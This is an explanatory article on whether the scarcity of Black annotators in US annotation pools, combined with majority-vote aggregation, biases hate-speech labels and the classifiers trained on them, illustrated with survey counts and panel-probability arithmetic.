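# Underrepresentation of Black annotators and racial bias in aggregated hate-speech labels

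## How hate-speech labels are made

A hate-speech dataset is a collection of online posts, each with a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Several people, called annotators, usually judge each post, and the makers of the dataset combine their judgements into one label, most often by majority vote. Engineers use the labelled posts to train classifiers, programs that predict the label a new post would receive. Platforms use classifiers to block posts, limit their spread or decide which ones a human moderator sees first.

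A single label stands in for several annotators' opinions, so it depends on who the annotators are. Black people are frequent targets of hate speech online. If few annotators are Black, a majority label may follow white annotators' opinions more closely than Black annotators', and a classifier trained on such labels may do the same. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) argued more generally, in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, that reducing many judgements to one can leave some social groups' perspectives out of the finished dataset.

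### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech has no agreed definition. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 23 had no definition, 71 used an earlier one and 41 used a new one. Most definitions cover text that attacks or demeans people for their group identity. A United Nations definition from 2019 lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and allows for other kinds of identity.

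Offensive language is a looser category of insults, swearing and slurs, with or without an attack on a group. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, made it a separate class because people often use highly offensive words without expressing hatred. Their examples include African Americans using a respelled form of the n-word in everyday conversation and people of any background quoting rap lyrics.

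Toxicity, unlike hate speech, is a concept that comes from efforts to keep comment sections usable. Since 2017, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The comment doesn't have to target a group, so abuse about somebody's cooking is toxic without being hate speech. A polite essay on the inferiority of some race is hate speech, though it contains little rudeness. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that some used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the mismatch. They also found that Jigsaw's instructions to annotators were broader than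 its public definition, since a comment could be labeled toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but a decade of research relies on its scores.

These distinctions matter because much of the research on race and annotation measured toxicity or offensiveness. Black and white annotators could disagree about which comments are rude but agree about which ones attack a group, or the reverse.

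### One post, from collection to score

Keyword selection is the most common way to choose posts for hate-speech datasets, and Wang and colleagues counted 73 datasets that use it. Fewer than 3 percent of Twitter posts are hateful, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021), so choosing tweets at random means paying annotators to read mostly harmless ones. Davidson and colleagues instead searched Twitter for terms that internet users had reported as hate speech to the website Hatebase. The search led them to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets, and from these they drew a random 25,000 that contained a listed term. Keyword selection misses hatred expressed without the listed words and adds many posts that contain them but may not be hateful, such as a tweet quoting a rap lyric that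 includes a listed slur.

Davidson and colleagues hired workers through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The guidelines included a definition of hate speech, a paragraph explaining it, and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how much such instructions constrain annotators, using 200 tweets from this same dataset and 60 annotators in three groups of 20. Annotators asked for their personal feeling about each tweet agreed with one another 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for those given only a short definition and 94 percent for those given detailed guidelines. Davidson's workers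 had slightly more than a short definition but far less than detailed guidelines, so their personal views probably had plenty of room to affect their labels.

The tweet then goes to a panel, the small group of annotators who label that post. According to *HateCheck* (2020), which reused Davidson's data, the panel had three members for 92 percent of the tweets and between four and nine for the rest. HateXplain, a widely used dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, also used three annotators per post. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports that 621 workers took a pilot test and the researchers kept the 253 they judged able to classify accurately. Because a test of accuracy presupposes correct answers, it removes careless workers but may also remove careful ones who judge hate speech by a different standard, before any vote takes place.

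Suppose two of the three annotators find the lyric offensive and one finds it hateful. The tweet's aggregated label, the single label that stands for the whole panel, is "offensive" by majority vote, and the training label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Disagreement is common: in Davidson's data, a majority chose "hate speech" for about 5 percent of tweets, but the choice was unanimous for only 1.3 percent, so at least one annotator disagreed on roughly three out of four tweets with a hate-speech majority. In HateXplain, all three annotators chose different classes for 919 posts, and Mathew and colleagues left these posts out of their analysis because they had no majority label.

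Majority vote is the usual way to resolve disagreements between annotators. Wang and colleagues found 48 datasets that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in more annotators, eight that settle disagreements in meetings and nine that discard posts on which annotators disagree.

Finally, researchers train a classifier on the labelled tweets. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each feature of the text (here mostly words and short sequences of words) a weight for or against each class. For a new tweet, the classifier computes a probability for each class and picks the highest. It found 61 percent of the tweets labelled as hate speech, and 44 percent of the tweets it classified as hate speech had that label. Both figures measure agreement with the panels' aggregated labels, so a classifier that matched every majority label would score perfectly even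 if some annotators had disagreed with those labels.

Commercial services often return a score instead of a class. Perspective's score runs from 0 to 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it corresponds neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators, so 0.8 does not mean "very toxic" or "80 percent of people would object". Users choose a threshold and treat everything that scores above it as toxic.

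### Cohen's kappa

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of posts on which two annotators agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

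Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts, and each marks ten as hateful, including five that both mark. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. If each had marked ten posts at random, both would be expected to choose "hateful" for 1 percent of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and "not hateful" for 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each annotator instead marked 50 posts as hateful and observed agreement stayed at 0.90, chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80.

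The same raw agreement thus gives very different kappas depending on how rare the label is, and hate speech is rare. Rahman and colleagues had three workers label each tweet and measured 72 percent raw agreement, but only 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. A statistic less sensitive to rare labels gave 0.58 on the same data. In the guidelines experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for annotators following their feelings and 0.78 for those with detailed guidelines. These two kappas can be fairly compared because both groups labelled the same tweets.

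Prabhakaran and colleagues used kappa to compare each annotator's labels with the majority labels on the posts that annotator had seen. A low value means that the finished dataset poorly reflects that person's judgement. Researchers can then average these values by race to compare Black and white annotators. But if the two groups received different posts, part of any gap could come from the posts.

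### Soft labels

A dataset can also keep the annotators' split as a soft label. The soft label for the rap lyric is one third hateful, two thirds offensive and zero for neither, whereas majority vote gives offensive a one and the other two categories zero. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts in HateXplain. Of the 950 test posts with disagreement, 405 were split purely between "hate speech" and "offensive", so much of the lost information is about the boundary between those two categories.

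Muhumuza and colleagues trained the language model BERT once on majority labels and once on soft labels, which keep the split among annotators. Overall accuracy was 69.1 percent both times, but the soft labels lowered the model's average confidence in its mistakes at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts from 0.71 to 0.65. Jigsaw has released toxicity data that allows similar training. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes comments with three to ten annotators each, published so that models can learn to predict the probability that an individual will find a comment toxic.

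Soft labels record how many annotators dissented but not who they were, which limits their use for questions about race. The one vote for "hateful" on the rap lyric could have come from the only Black member of the panel or from anyone else. To find out, a researcher needs each annotator's individual labels and race, and few datasets provide both. Of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey, 78 report nothing about annotators' demographics.

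### Why a single label became standard

The practice of combining several annotators' labels into one has its origin in statistics. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating true labels and each annotator's reliability at the same time. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that they treated disagreement as a nuisance to average away. This works well if every post has one right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. Under those conditions, three annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time will produce a correct majority about 90 percent of the time, and larger panels do better. Labels are also combined because standard methods of training and testing classifiers expect one answer per example.

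The justification for aggregating labels depends on why annotators disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes the assumption explicit in a statistical model. In the simple version, each post has one true value, which annotators report with error. In the extended version, each annotator may have their own true value, which differs from the common one and is also reported with error. Random errors cancel out as the panel grows, but differences shared by members of a group do not. If white annotators tended to set a different threshold for hate speech than Black annotators, a bigger panel from a mostly white pool would only estimate the white annotators' threshold more precisely.

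HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions, which allows a partial check on whether disagreement comes from carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues examined pairs of annotators who disagreed about the same post, with one labeling it "hate speech" and the other "offensive." In 58 percent of these pairs, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least half of all the words either one highlighted. This fits a difference in thresholds better than inattention, since the annotators apparently noticed much the same words but weighed them differently. The dataset has no information on annotators' backgrounds, so it cannot show whether the thresholds are related to race.

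### The claim in four premises

The argument that scarce Black annotators lead to biased labels and biased classifiers has four parts:

1. Black people are scarce in annotation pools, meaning among all the annotators who work on a dataset.
2. Black annotators judge some posts differently from other annotators.
3. Majority vote hides the difference, so the aggregated label follows the larger group.
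4. Classifiers trained on the aggregated labels inherit the result.

Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. Black annotators might be scarce but judge posts much as other annotators do, so their scarcity would have little effect on the vote. They might judge differently on average but vary so much among themselves that an annotator's race barely predicts a given vote. The labels might be skewed on a few hundred contested posts without noticeably affecting a classifier trained on tens of thousands.

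The conclusion could also be true for another reason. Annotators of every race might tend to mark posts as offensive when they are written in African American English (AAE), a set of varieties of US English common among, but not limited to, Black speakers. A classifier would then penalise AAE even if the annotation pool matched the population exactly, and recruiting more Black annotators would not fix it. A classifier's bias is therefore not, on its own, evidence about who labelled the data.

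Some of the evidence also comes from related tasks. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared racial groups using a dataset of sentiment labels (whether a text is positive or negative), because it recorded annotators' race alongside their individual answers. Applying that finding to hate speech is an inference.

Most of the research comes from the United States and concerns English. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 75 hate-speech datasets in eight major languages and found that 39 percent were in English. Most of the users who posted the English tweets and could be located were in the United States or the United Kingdom, well above those countries' share of English speakers. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) reports that English datasets either ignore where annotators live or draw them from one or two countries.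 "Black annotators" in this literature therefore mostly means Black Americans, and the results may not apply to Black people in Britain, Brazil or South Africa, where the slurs and racial categories differ.

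## How many annotators are Black

Researchers have found that between 5 and 10 percent of workers in several large US annotation pools were Black, compared with 12 or 13 percent of the national population. A few smaller pools have a much higher share. Most hate-speech datasets don't report their annotators' race, so the evidence that Black annotators are underrepresented comes from a handful of counts, several of which are from other kinds of work.

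### Three yardsticks

Whether Black annotators are underrepresented depends on the comparison group. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) mentions three groups that online workers tend not to resemble: the population of the region they come from, the users of the eventual system, and the people its decisions affect. For hate speech, the last group includes the people a post targets.

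The national population is the easiest comparison to use. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives the US Census Bureau's 2023 estimate that 12.03 percent of the population is Black. A platform's users are a better comparison when a classifier will moderate that platform, but this requires a racial breakdown of the users, and many datasets mix platforms. The University of California, Berkeley's Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, so it would need three breakdowns.

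The corpus records both the race of annotators and the groups that posts target, and *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) tabulates both. Black people account for 9.2 percent of the race entries for annotators and 33.9 percent of those for targets, while white people account for 74.2 and 14.5 percent. The Black share of annotators was about three quarters of the Black share of the national population and about a quarter of the Black share of targets.

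The share of annotators who are Black is probably closer to 10 percent. There are 8,589 race entries, but most other questions about annotators drew about 7,900 answers, so some annotators must have given more than one race. This correction narrows the gap with the census but barely changes the gap with the targets.

One weakness of comparing annotators with targets is that the result depends on which posts researchers collect. A dataset built from a list of anti-Black slurs would make almost any annotation pool seem to have too few Black people, while a dataset about hatred of Muslims would not.

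The right comparison also depends on the country. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant TikTok comments, used six annotators living in Germany, five white and one Asian, so the American census is not a suitable comparison. Since the comments concern immigrants, it probably matters more that two of the six were not native German speakers.

### Annotators and annotations

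All these percentages are shares of annotators, but some annotators label far more items than others. Fleisig and colleagues note that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can end up reflecting its most prolific annotators.

Suppose a pool of 100 annotators includes 12 who are Black, which matches the census share. If ten white annotators do half the work and the other 90 people share the rest equally, Black annotators supply 12/90 of the remaining half, or 6.7 percent of all annotations, well below their census share.

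*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which describes how the Berkeley corpus was created, reports that each annotator received 26 comments. In the version that Giorgi and colleagues analysed, annotators had labelled about 17 posts each, with little variation, so each racial group's share of the annotators should be close to its share of the annotations.

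Black annotators can also supply a larger share of the ratings than their share of the annotators. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of how people rate toxic language, had 173 participants, 20 percent of them Black. The researchers sought six ratings for every post, two each from Black workers, white conservatives and white liberals. Black participants were therefore meant to supply a third of the ratings, which would require about twice as many from each of them, on average, as from each participant of another race. Because the researchers set quotas, the 20 percent figure is not evidence of what share of participants would have been Black without them.

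### Measured pools

The annotators of the Berkeley corpus came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two other counts cover Mechanical Turk workers who did different tasks. *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022) surveyed US workers who had written trivia questions for a question-answering dataset. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) asked some of the marketplace's top-rated US workers about imaginary technology products.

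Large AI companies now get much of their labelling from contractors. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed US workers at 28 such firms, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI. Google hired US workers through a vendor to judge whether replies from its chatbot LaMDA were unsafe. For *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025) asked people from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, whether a tool used in kidney transplants was fair.

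| Source | Date of the work | People | Black share | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giorgi and colleagues | Aug–Sep 2019 | 8,472 | 9.2% of race entries | labelling hate speech |
| Saravanos and colleagues | Dec 2019–Feb 2020 | 564 | 4.8% | product survey |
| Sen and colleagues | published 2022 | 400 | 7% | writing trivia questions |
| Google's LaMDA safety pool | published 2022 | 116 | 27% | judging chatbot replies |
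| Telukunta and colleagues | Dec 2023 | 83 | 19% | fairness survey |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Apr–Jul 2025 | 160 | 8% | many kinds of AI data work |

Chance can't easily explain the low Mechanical Turk figures. For a random sample of 400, the 95 percent margin of error around 7 percent is about two and a half points, so even the top of the range is well below the 13 percent that Sen and colleagues took from the census. For 4.8 percent of a sample of 564, the margin is under two points. But 116 of the 516 question writers didn't answer the survey, and they may differ from those who did. These counts are also several years old, and only the Berkeley one comes from people labelling hate speech. Applying the other two to hate-speech datasets means inferring who labelled the data from who was available on the marketplace.

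The 2025 figure for contractors is the most recent and the least reliable. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks, so it reached people connected to those networks. The 8 percent is a share of the respondents who gave their race. Respondents' jobs ranged from rating search results to evaluating internet safety, and the survey does not separate out people who label hate speech.

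The high figures need as much caution. Nineteen percent of Telukunta's 83 participants is about 16 people, and a sample that small is compatible with a true share of about 12 to 29 percent. For its 27 percent figure, Google counted people of several ethnicities once under each, and it had deliberately tried to recruit a representative range of people. In a separate group that held conversations with the same chatbot, 13 percent of respondents were Black. Still, the safety pool is a real exception, and its members did work fairly close to labelling hate speech.

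Other recent evidence suggests that researchers can find Black participants on Prolific when they look for them. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of toxicity ratings from 828 US annotators, covers eight target groups, including Black people, that were chosen partly because they were well represented on Prolific. This is some evidence against a general shortage, though "well represented" is not a precise measure. A share measured in 2023 may also be out of date. Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* describes how a single video shifted its participants towards young women within weeks. The company said that until then it had balanced the demographics of samples only where data quality required it.

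Percentages mean little in very small pools. *SMARTER* (2025) recruited 14 Mechanical Turk workers to assess explanations of hate-speech labels. Two of them, or 14 percent, were Black, which is slightly above the national share, but without one of those two the figure would have been 8 percent. *Hatemoji* (2021), a dataset of hateful posts containing emoji, had 11 trained annotators. Seven were white, and the backgrounds listed for the rest include Turkish, Middle Eastern, and mixed white and South Asian.

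### Missing and merged categories

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 78 datasets report nothing about their annotators, including Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset, on which much later research depends. Of the other datasets, 33 report age and 33 report gender, but only 16 report race or ethnicity. Several of those 16 are in Danish, Dutch, Indonesian or Brazilian Portuguese, so they provide no information about Black Americans.

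The survey slightly overstates how much is unknown, however. It counts the Berkeley corpus among the 78, although the released data include the annotators' self-reported race. Other datasets may also contain information that the papers introducing them omit. For the rest, the documentation does not show whether Black annotators were scarce, and a low share on Mechanical Turk in 2019 is only a rough guide to projects on other platforms.

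Researchers sometimes merge the racial categories in their data. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) compared white annotators with people of colour in the Berkeley corpus. In Giorgi and colleagues' table, Black people account for 791 of the 2,216 race entries other than white, or 36 percent, so a result for people of colour in that corpus rests mostly on annotators who are not Black. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) similarly grouped the 262 annotators of POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings, as 197 white and 65 non-white. They came from a pool designed to be roughly representative of the United States, but the grouping doesn't show how many of the 65 were Black.

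### Black annotators outside the United States

American companies also send labelling work to Africa. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the contractor Sama paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to review tens of thousands of passages of toxic text, including hate speech, so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to detect and filter it. If a similar team in Kenya or Nigeria labelled posts written by Americans, nearly all of its members would probably be Black. By a simple racial count, the pool would exceed all three yardsticks, even though it might include no African Americans.

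American forms tend not to distinguish African Americans from recent African immigrants. Saravanos and colleagues, for example, used one category, "Black or African American", which would cover both groups. This may matter little within the United States, since most people who tick the box are African American, but it matters a great deal for a team in Nairobi.

Whether the Kenyan annotators can stand in for African Americans depends on the post. If it compares Black people to animals, it attacks a group they belong to, and they need no American background to see the insult. If it jokes about welfare or fried chicken, they may not know the stereotype. If it is a friendly exchange in AAE, understanding it depends on familiarity with that variety of English, which a Kenyan may have picked up from films and music or may not have at all. A white American who grew up among AAE speakers might understand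 the exchange better.

*AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets in African languages, trained native speakers as annotators because people who knew these languages were unavailable on Mechanical Turk or Prolific. These annotators are well placed to judge a tweet in Hausa, but that does not qualify them to judge one from Atlanta.

For US posts, then, the first premise is about African Americans, and hiring annotators in Nairobi would not make it false. The Kenyan team's labels might still resemble African Americans' labels. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same posts and record annotators' country and language as well as race.

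### Why the shortfall arises

There is less evidence about the causes of the shortfall than for the shortfall itself. Fewer Black people may join the platforms in the first place. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that people who do not speak AAE are overrepresented on Mechanical Turk, which fits a low Black share, although language and race are not the same. *From Plantations to Platforms* (Akanegbu, 2026), a review of research on race, labour and AI, describes a wider employment pattern in which Black and Hispanic workers are underrepresented in the high-tech sector and more often concentrated in lower-paid technology jobs outside it. Annotation is low-paid technology work, so this pattern alone might suggest that Black people would be overrepresented among annotators.

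Qualification filters could further reduce the share of Black annotators. Sen and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 98 percent approval rate. Someone who completes 50 tasks a day needs 100 working days to qualify, so the rule favours long-time workers, and newcomers can't quickly change the racial make-up of the pool. Saravanos and colleagues required 1,000 approved tasks, the same approval rate and Amazon's "Master" status, and got the lowest Black share in the table. But the pools also differed in date and task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters. A better test would compare the racial make-up of one pool of workers before and after applying a filter.

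There is a little direct evidence on whether attention checks change the racial mix of annotators. Saravanos and colleagues found that 22 percent of their participants failed at least one check, but they found no significant correlation between race and passing or failing. Removing inattentive workers would therefore probably have changed the racial mix little, although with only 27 Black participants the test could have missed a modest difference. Prolific now runs more than 50 checks on people before they reach any study, including identity verification and tests of attention and comprehension, according to *What's New*, a company update from April (Osbourne, 2026). Judging how these checks affect the pool's racial mix would require pass rates by race.

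Low pay is another possible cause of underrepresentation. Saravanos and colleagues cite a median of $3.01 an hour for US workers on Mechanical Turk in 2019. They paid over $22 an hour, yet only 4.8 percent of their pool was Black. This is weak evidence against pay as a cause, because only workers who had built up a record at the usual rates could take part. The Berkeley project paid $7 for a median of 49 minutes, or about $8.60 an hour. Workers for contractors in the 2025 survey reported a median of $15, and Telukunta and colleagues paid $11.58. The Black share does not rise with pay across these pools, but the pools differ in too many other ways to rule out an effect.

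Hate-speech labelling has a deterrent that trivia questions lack, because a Black annotator may spend hours reading attacks on Black people. Fleisig and colleagues warn that asking minority groups for their judgements can place an undue burden on them. Wang and colleagues found only nine papers that discuss the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers, with measures such as letting people stop at any time. If Black annotators decline such work or quit early more often than others, the pool for a hate-speech dataset would be whiter than the platform it came from. The Berkeley corpus gives no sign of this, since its share of Black annotators is higher than in the two Mechanical Turk pools that did other work. Only refusal and dropout rates by race could show whether it happens. Experience of abuse does not always keep people away, as seven of the 11 *Hatemoji* annotators had been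 targets of it online.

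## What majority vote does to a small group

The racial mix of an annotation pool affects a label only through the few people who judge that post. Suppose Black annotators supply a share q of all annotations, and each place on a panel goes to an annotator drawn at random. Any one place goes to someone who isn't Black with probability 1 − q, so a panel of k people has no Black member with probability

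(1 − q)^k

If q is 7 percent, the share of Black annotators Sen and colleagues measured on Mechanical Turk, about 70 percent of five-person panels have no Black member. If q is 13 percent, the census share they compared it with, about 50 percent have none. For three-person panels, the size used in HateXplain and in most of Davidson's data, the figures are about 80 percent and 66 percent. A panel would need 42 people at 7 percent, or 22 at 13 percent, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one Black annotator.

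Being on a panel is also not the same as deciding its label. Black annotators form the majority of a five-person panel only when they hold at least three places, which happens with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

This is about 0.3 percent when q is 7 percent and 1.8 percent when q is 13 percent.

### How well random panels describe real ones

American courts have debated the same arithmetic for juries. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), reproduced by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court rejected five-person criminal juries partly because small juries often lack anyone who holds a minority view. If 10 percent of a community holds the view, 53.1 percent of six-member juries and 28.2 percent of twelve-member juries would have no member who holds it.

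Real juries follow the formula only roughly. In *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi et al. as Amici Curiae*, a Supreme Court filing by jury scholars, Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where 25 percent of potential jurors were Black. Random draws would leave about 18 percent of six-person juries and 3 percent of twelve-person juries without a Black member, but the actual figures were 28.1 and 2.1 percent.

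Annotation panels also differ from random draws. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, found that one annotator had labeled 5,730 HateXplain posts, or 28 percent of the dataset. If that annotator isn't Black and Black annotators made 7 percent of all annotations, about 85 percent of the panels that include this person have no Black member, compared with 80 percent under random assignment.

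A lone dissenter also has less power among annotators than on a jury that must be unanimous. A juror can argue with the others and block a verdict. Annotators usually label alone, and majority vote discards a single dissenting label.

### One invented post

If Black and other annotators always voted as opposing blocs, the majority label would match Black annotators' opinion only when they formed a majority of the panel. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated something close to this in *NUTMEG*, with 150 annotators split 80/20 into two groups and five annotations for each of 500 items. The groups held opposite opinions on some items and the same opinion on the rest. As the share of divisive items rose, majority vote still recovered the larger group's opinion but became less and less accurate for the smaller group's. By the formula above, a group with a 20 percent share has a majority on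 only 6 percent of five-person panels.

Real groups are divided internally, so a more realistic example needs a split within each. Take an invented post that 70 percent of Black annotators and 40 percent of other annotators would call hateful. A randomly drawn annotator calls it hateful with probability p = 0.4 + 0.3q, and a panel of five gives it that label with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

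The last two columns of the table apply only to this invented post.

| Black share of annotations | Panels with no Black member | Panels with a Black majority | Average share of votes for "hateful" | Panels that label the post hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 32% |
| 7% | 70% | 0.3% | 42% | 35% |
| 13% | 50% | 1.8% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 84% |

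Raising the Black share of annotators from 7 percent to the census level increases the chance of a "hateful" label from 35.4 to 38.7 percent. That is about 7 percent of the increase that an all-Black panel would produce.

The effect is small because one vote usually doesn't decide the outcome. The fifth vote matters only when the other four split two against two, which happens about 35 percent of the time if none of the four is Black. Replacing one member of an all-non-Black panel with a Black annotator raises the chance of a "hateful" label from 32 to 42 percent. But increasing the Black share of annotators from 7 to 13 percent puts an average of only 0.3 more Black members on each panel, which adds about three percentage points to that chance.

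Underrepresentation combines two problems. A pool that was half Black would label this invented post hateful 59 percent of the time, 24 points more often than a pool that was 7 percent Black. About three of those points come from Black annotators being below their share of the population. The other 21 come from Black people being a minority of the population, so recruiting to match the census would not close that part of the gap. Fleisig and colleagues similarly argue that diverse recruitment is not enough, because aggregated labels can misrepresent a population even when annotators are sampled uniformly. Majority vote could therefore hide Black annotators' opinions even if the first premise, that they are scarce relative to the population, were false.

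The same arithmetic applies when Black annotators are less likely to object. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 percent of Black annotators and 60 percent of others would call a friendly AAE tweet offensive. Panels of five would label it offensive 63 percent of the time if 7 percent of annotators were Black, and 59 percent of the time if 13 percent were. All-Black panels would do so 6 percent of the time.

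### When the census share would matter

Larger panels don't solve this, since they only follow the pool's majority opinion more closely. If b is the share of Black annotators who call a post hateful and w is the share of other annotators who do, with b larger than w and w below one half, a very large panel will call the post hateful once q exceeds

(0.5 − w) / (b − w)

For the first invented post, this tipping point is one third. A panel of 101 annotators would label the post "hateful" about 5 percent of the time if the annotator pool were 7 percent Black and 11 percent of the time if it were 13 percent Black, both lower than with five annotators. If the pool were 50 percent Black, the figure would rise to about 84 percent.

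The formula also identifies posts for which matching the census could change the result. If 48 percent of non-Black annotators and 70 percent of Black annotators called a post hateful, the tipping point would be a panel that is 9 percent Black. Raising the Black share to the census figure of 13 percent would change a very large panel's label from "not hateful" to "hateful." With a panel of five, it would only raise the chance of a "hateful" label from 49 to 52 percent.

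The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many posts are contested in this way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing the make-up of a jury altered 14 percent of toxicity classifications. The review calls majority vote "a primary site of demographic discrimination", but that claim is stronger than the arithmetic supports. If two groups judge a post alike, their shares of the panel don't affect the label. If nearly everyone outside the smaller group agrees on a label, even a large increase in that group's share may not change it.

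### Majority labels and averages

Averaged over random panels, the soft label for the first invented post is 0.4 + 0.3q, where q is the Black share of annotators. Unlike with a majority vote, each additional percentage point of Black annotators raises the label by the same amount, 0.003, whether their share starts at 7 or 70 percent.

For panels of five, the chance of a "hateful" majority changes faster than the soft label when between about 24 and 76 percent of the pool would call the post hateful, and more slowly outside that range. The first invented post falls inside it, so its chance of a "hateful" majority rose by 3.2 points while its soft label rose by 1.8.

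Suppose 70 percent of Black annotators but only 10 percent of others would call a post hateful. At a Black share of 7 percent, the average soft label is 14 percent, but only 2 percent of panels label the post hateful. At a Black share of 13 percent, the figures are 18 and 4 percent. The groups disagree more about this post than about the first, yet the majority labels barely reflect that disagreement.

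In real toxicity data, majority vote has made the less common judgement even rarer. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for sending difficult moderation cases to panels, analyses a dataset with five ratings per comment. "Toxic" made up 29 percent of the ratings but only 21 percent of the majority labels. These totals aren't broken down by race, so they don't show whose judgements were lost.

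Soft labels give each vote equal weight, so they do not make up for a shortage of Black annotators. A group that supplies 7 percent of the votes has 7 percent of the influence on the average. Reweighting the votes is a separate correction. A platform can also lose the advantage of soft labels by acting only when a score passes one half. The first invented post averages 42 percent at one share and 44 percent at the other, so it would stay online either way.

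### The votes that majority rule discards

A majority vote between two labels can discard up to one vote in three on a panel of three, two in five on a panel of five, and nearly half on a very large panel. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, point out that majority rule always removes the less popular opinion on each panel, whereas losing votes at random would make the data noisier without favouring anyone. The remaining votes can therefore give a worse estimate of average opinion than the full set. Fleisig and colleagues draw on this argument in their criticism of aggregated labels.

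On the first invented post, if Black annotators supply 7 percent of annotations, majority vote discards 37 percent of their votes and 30 percent of other annotators' votes. Black annotators' votes lose more often because the people they disagree with outnumber them, even though nobody has looked at an annotator's race or decided to give Black annotators less influence.

Discarded votes can also differ in content from the ones that remain. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) compared the majority labels in one dataset of sexist posts with the labels that the fewest annotators had chosen. The dataset had three annotators per post and detailed categories. Five less obvious categories, including dehumanisation and condescending advice, made up 26 percent of the least-chosen labels but only 11 percent of the majority labels.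 Annotators apparently agreed more readily on obvious abuse such as gendered slurs.

Some outvoted labels are mistakes. Pandya and colleagues sampled 100 posts with disagreement from a second dataset and asked an expert whether the outvoted label had a reasonable justification. They classed 69 percent of the disagreements as valid. One common source was compliments that rely on stereotypes, such as comparing women to delicate flowers. But "valid" meant only that someone could explain the label, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The study also didn't examine annotators' race, so it shows that dissent on a related task often has a reason, but not that Black annotators' dissent on hate speech does.

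### Other explanations for low agreement

If Black annotators agree with majority labels less often than white annotators do, as Prabhakaran and colleagues found for sentiment labels, one reason may be that they are outnumbered. Another may be that they disagree more among themselves. When a group splits evenly over a post, half its members will match the post's label whatever it is, and recruiting more people from that group will not change this.

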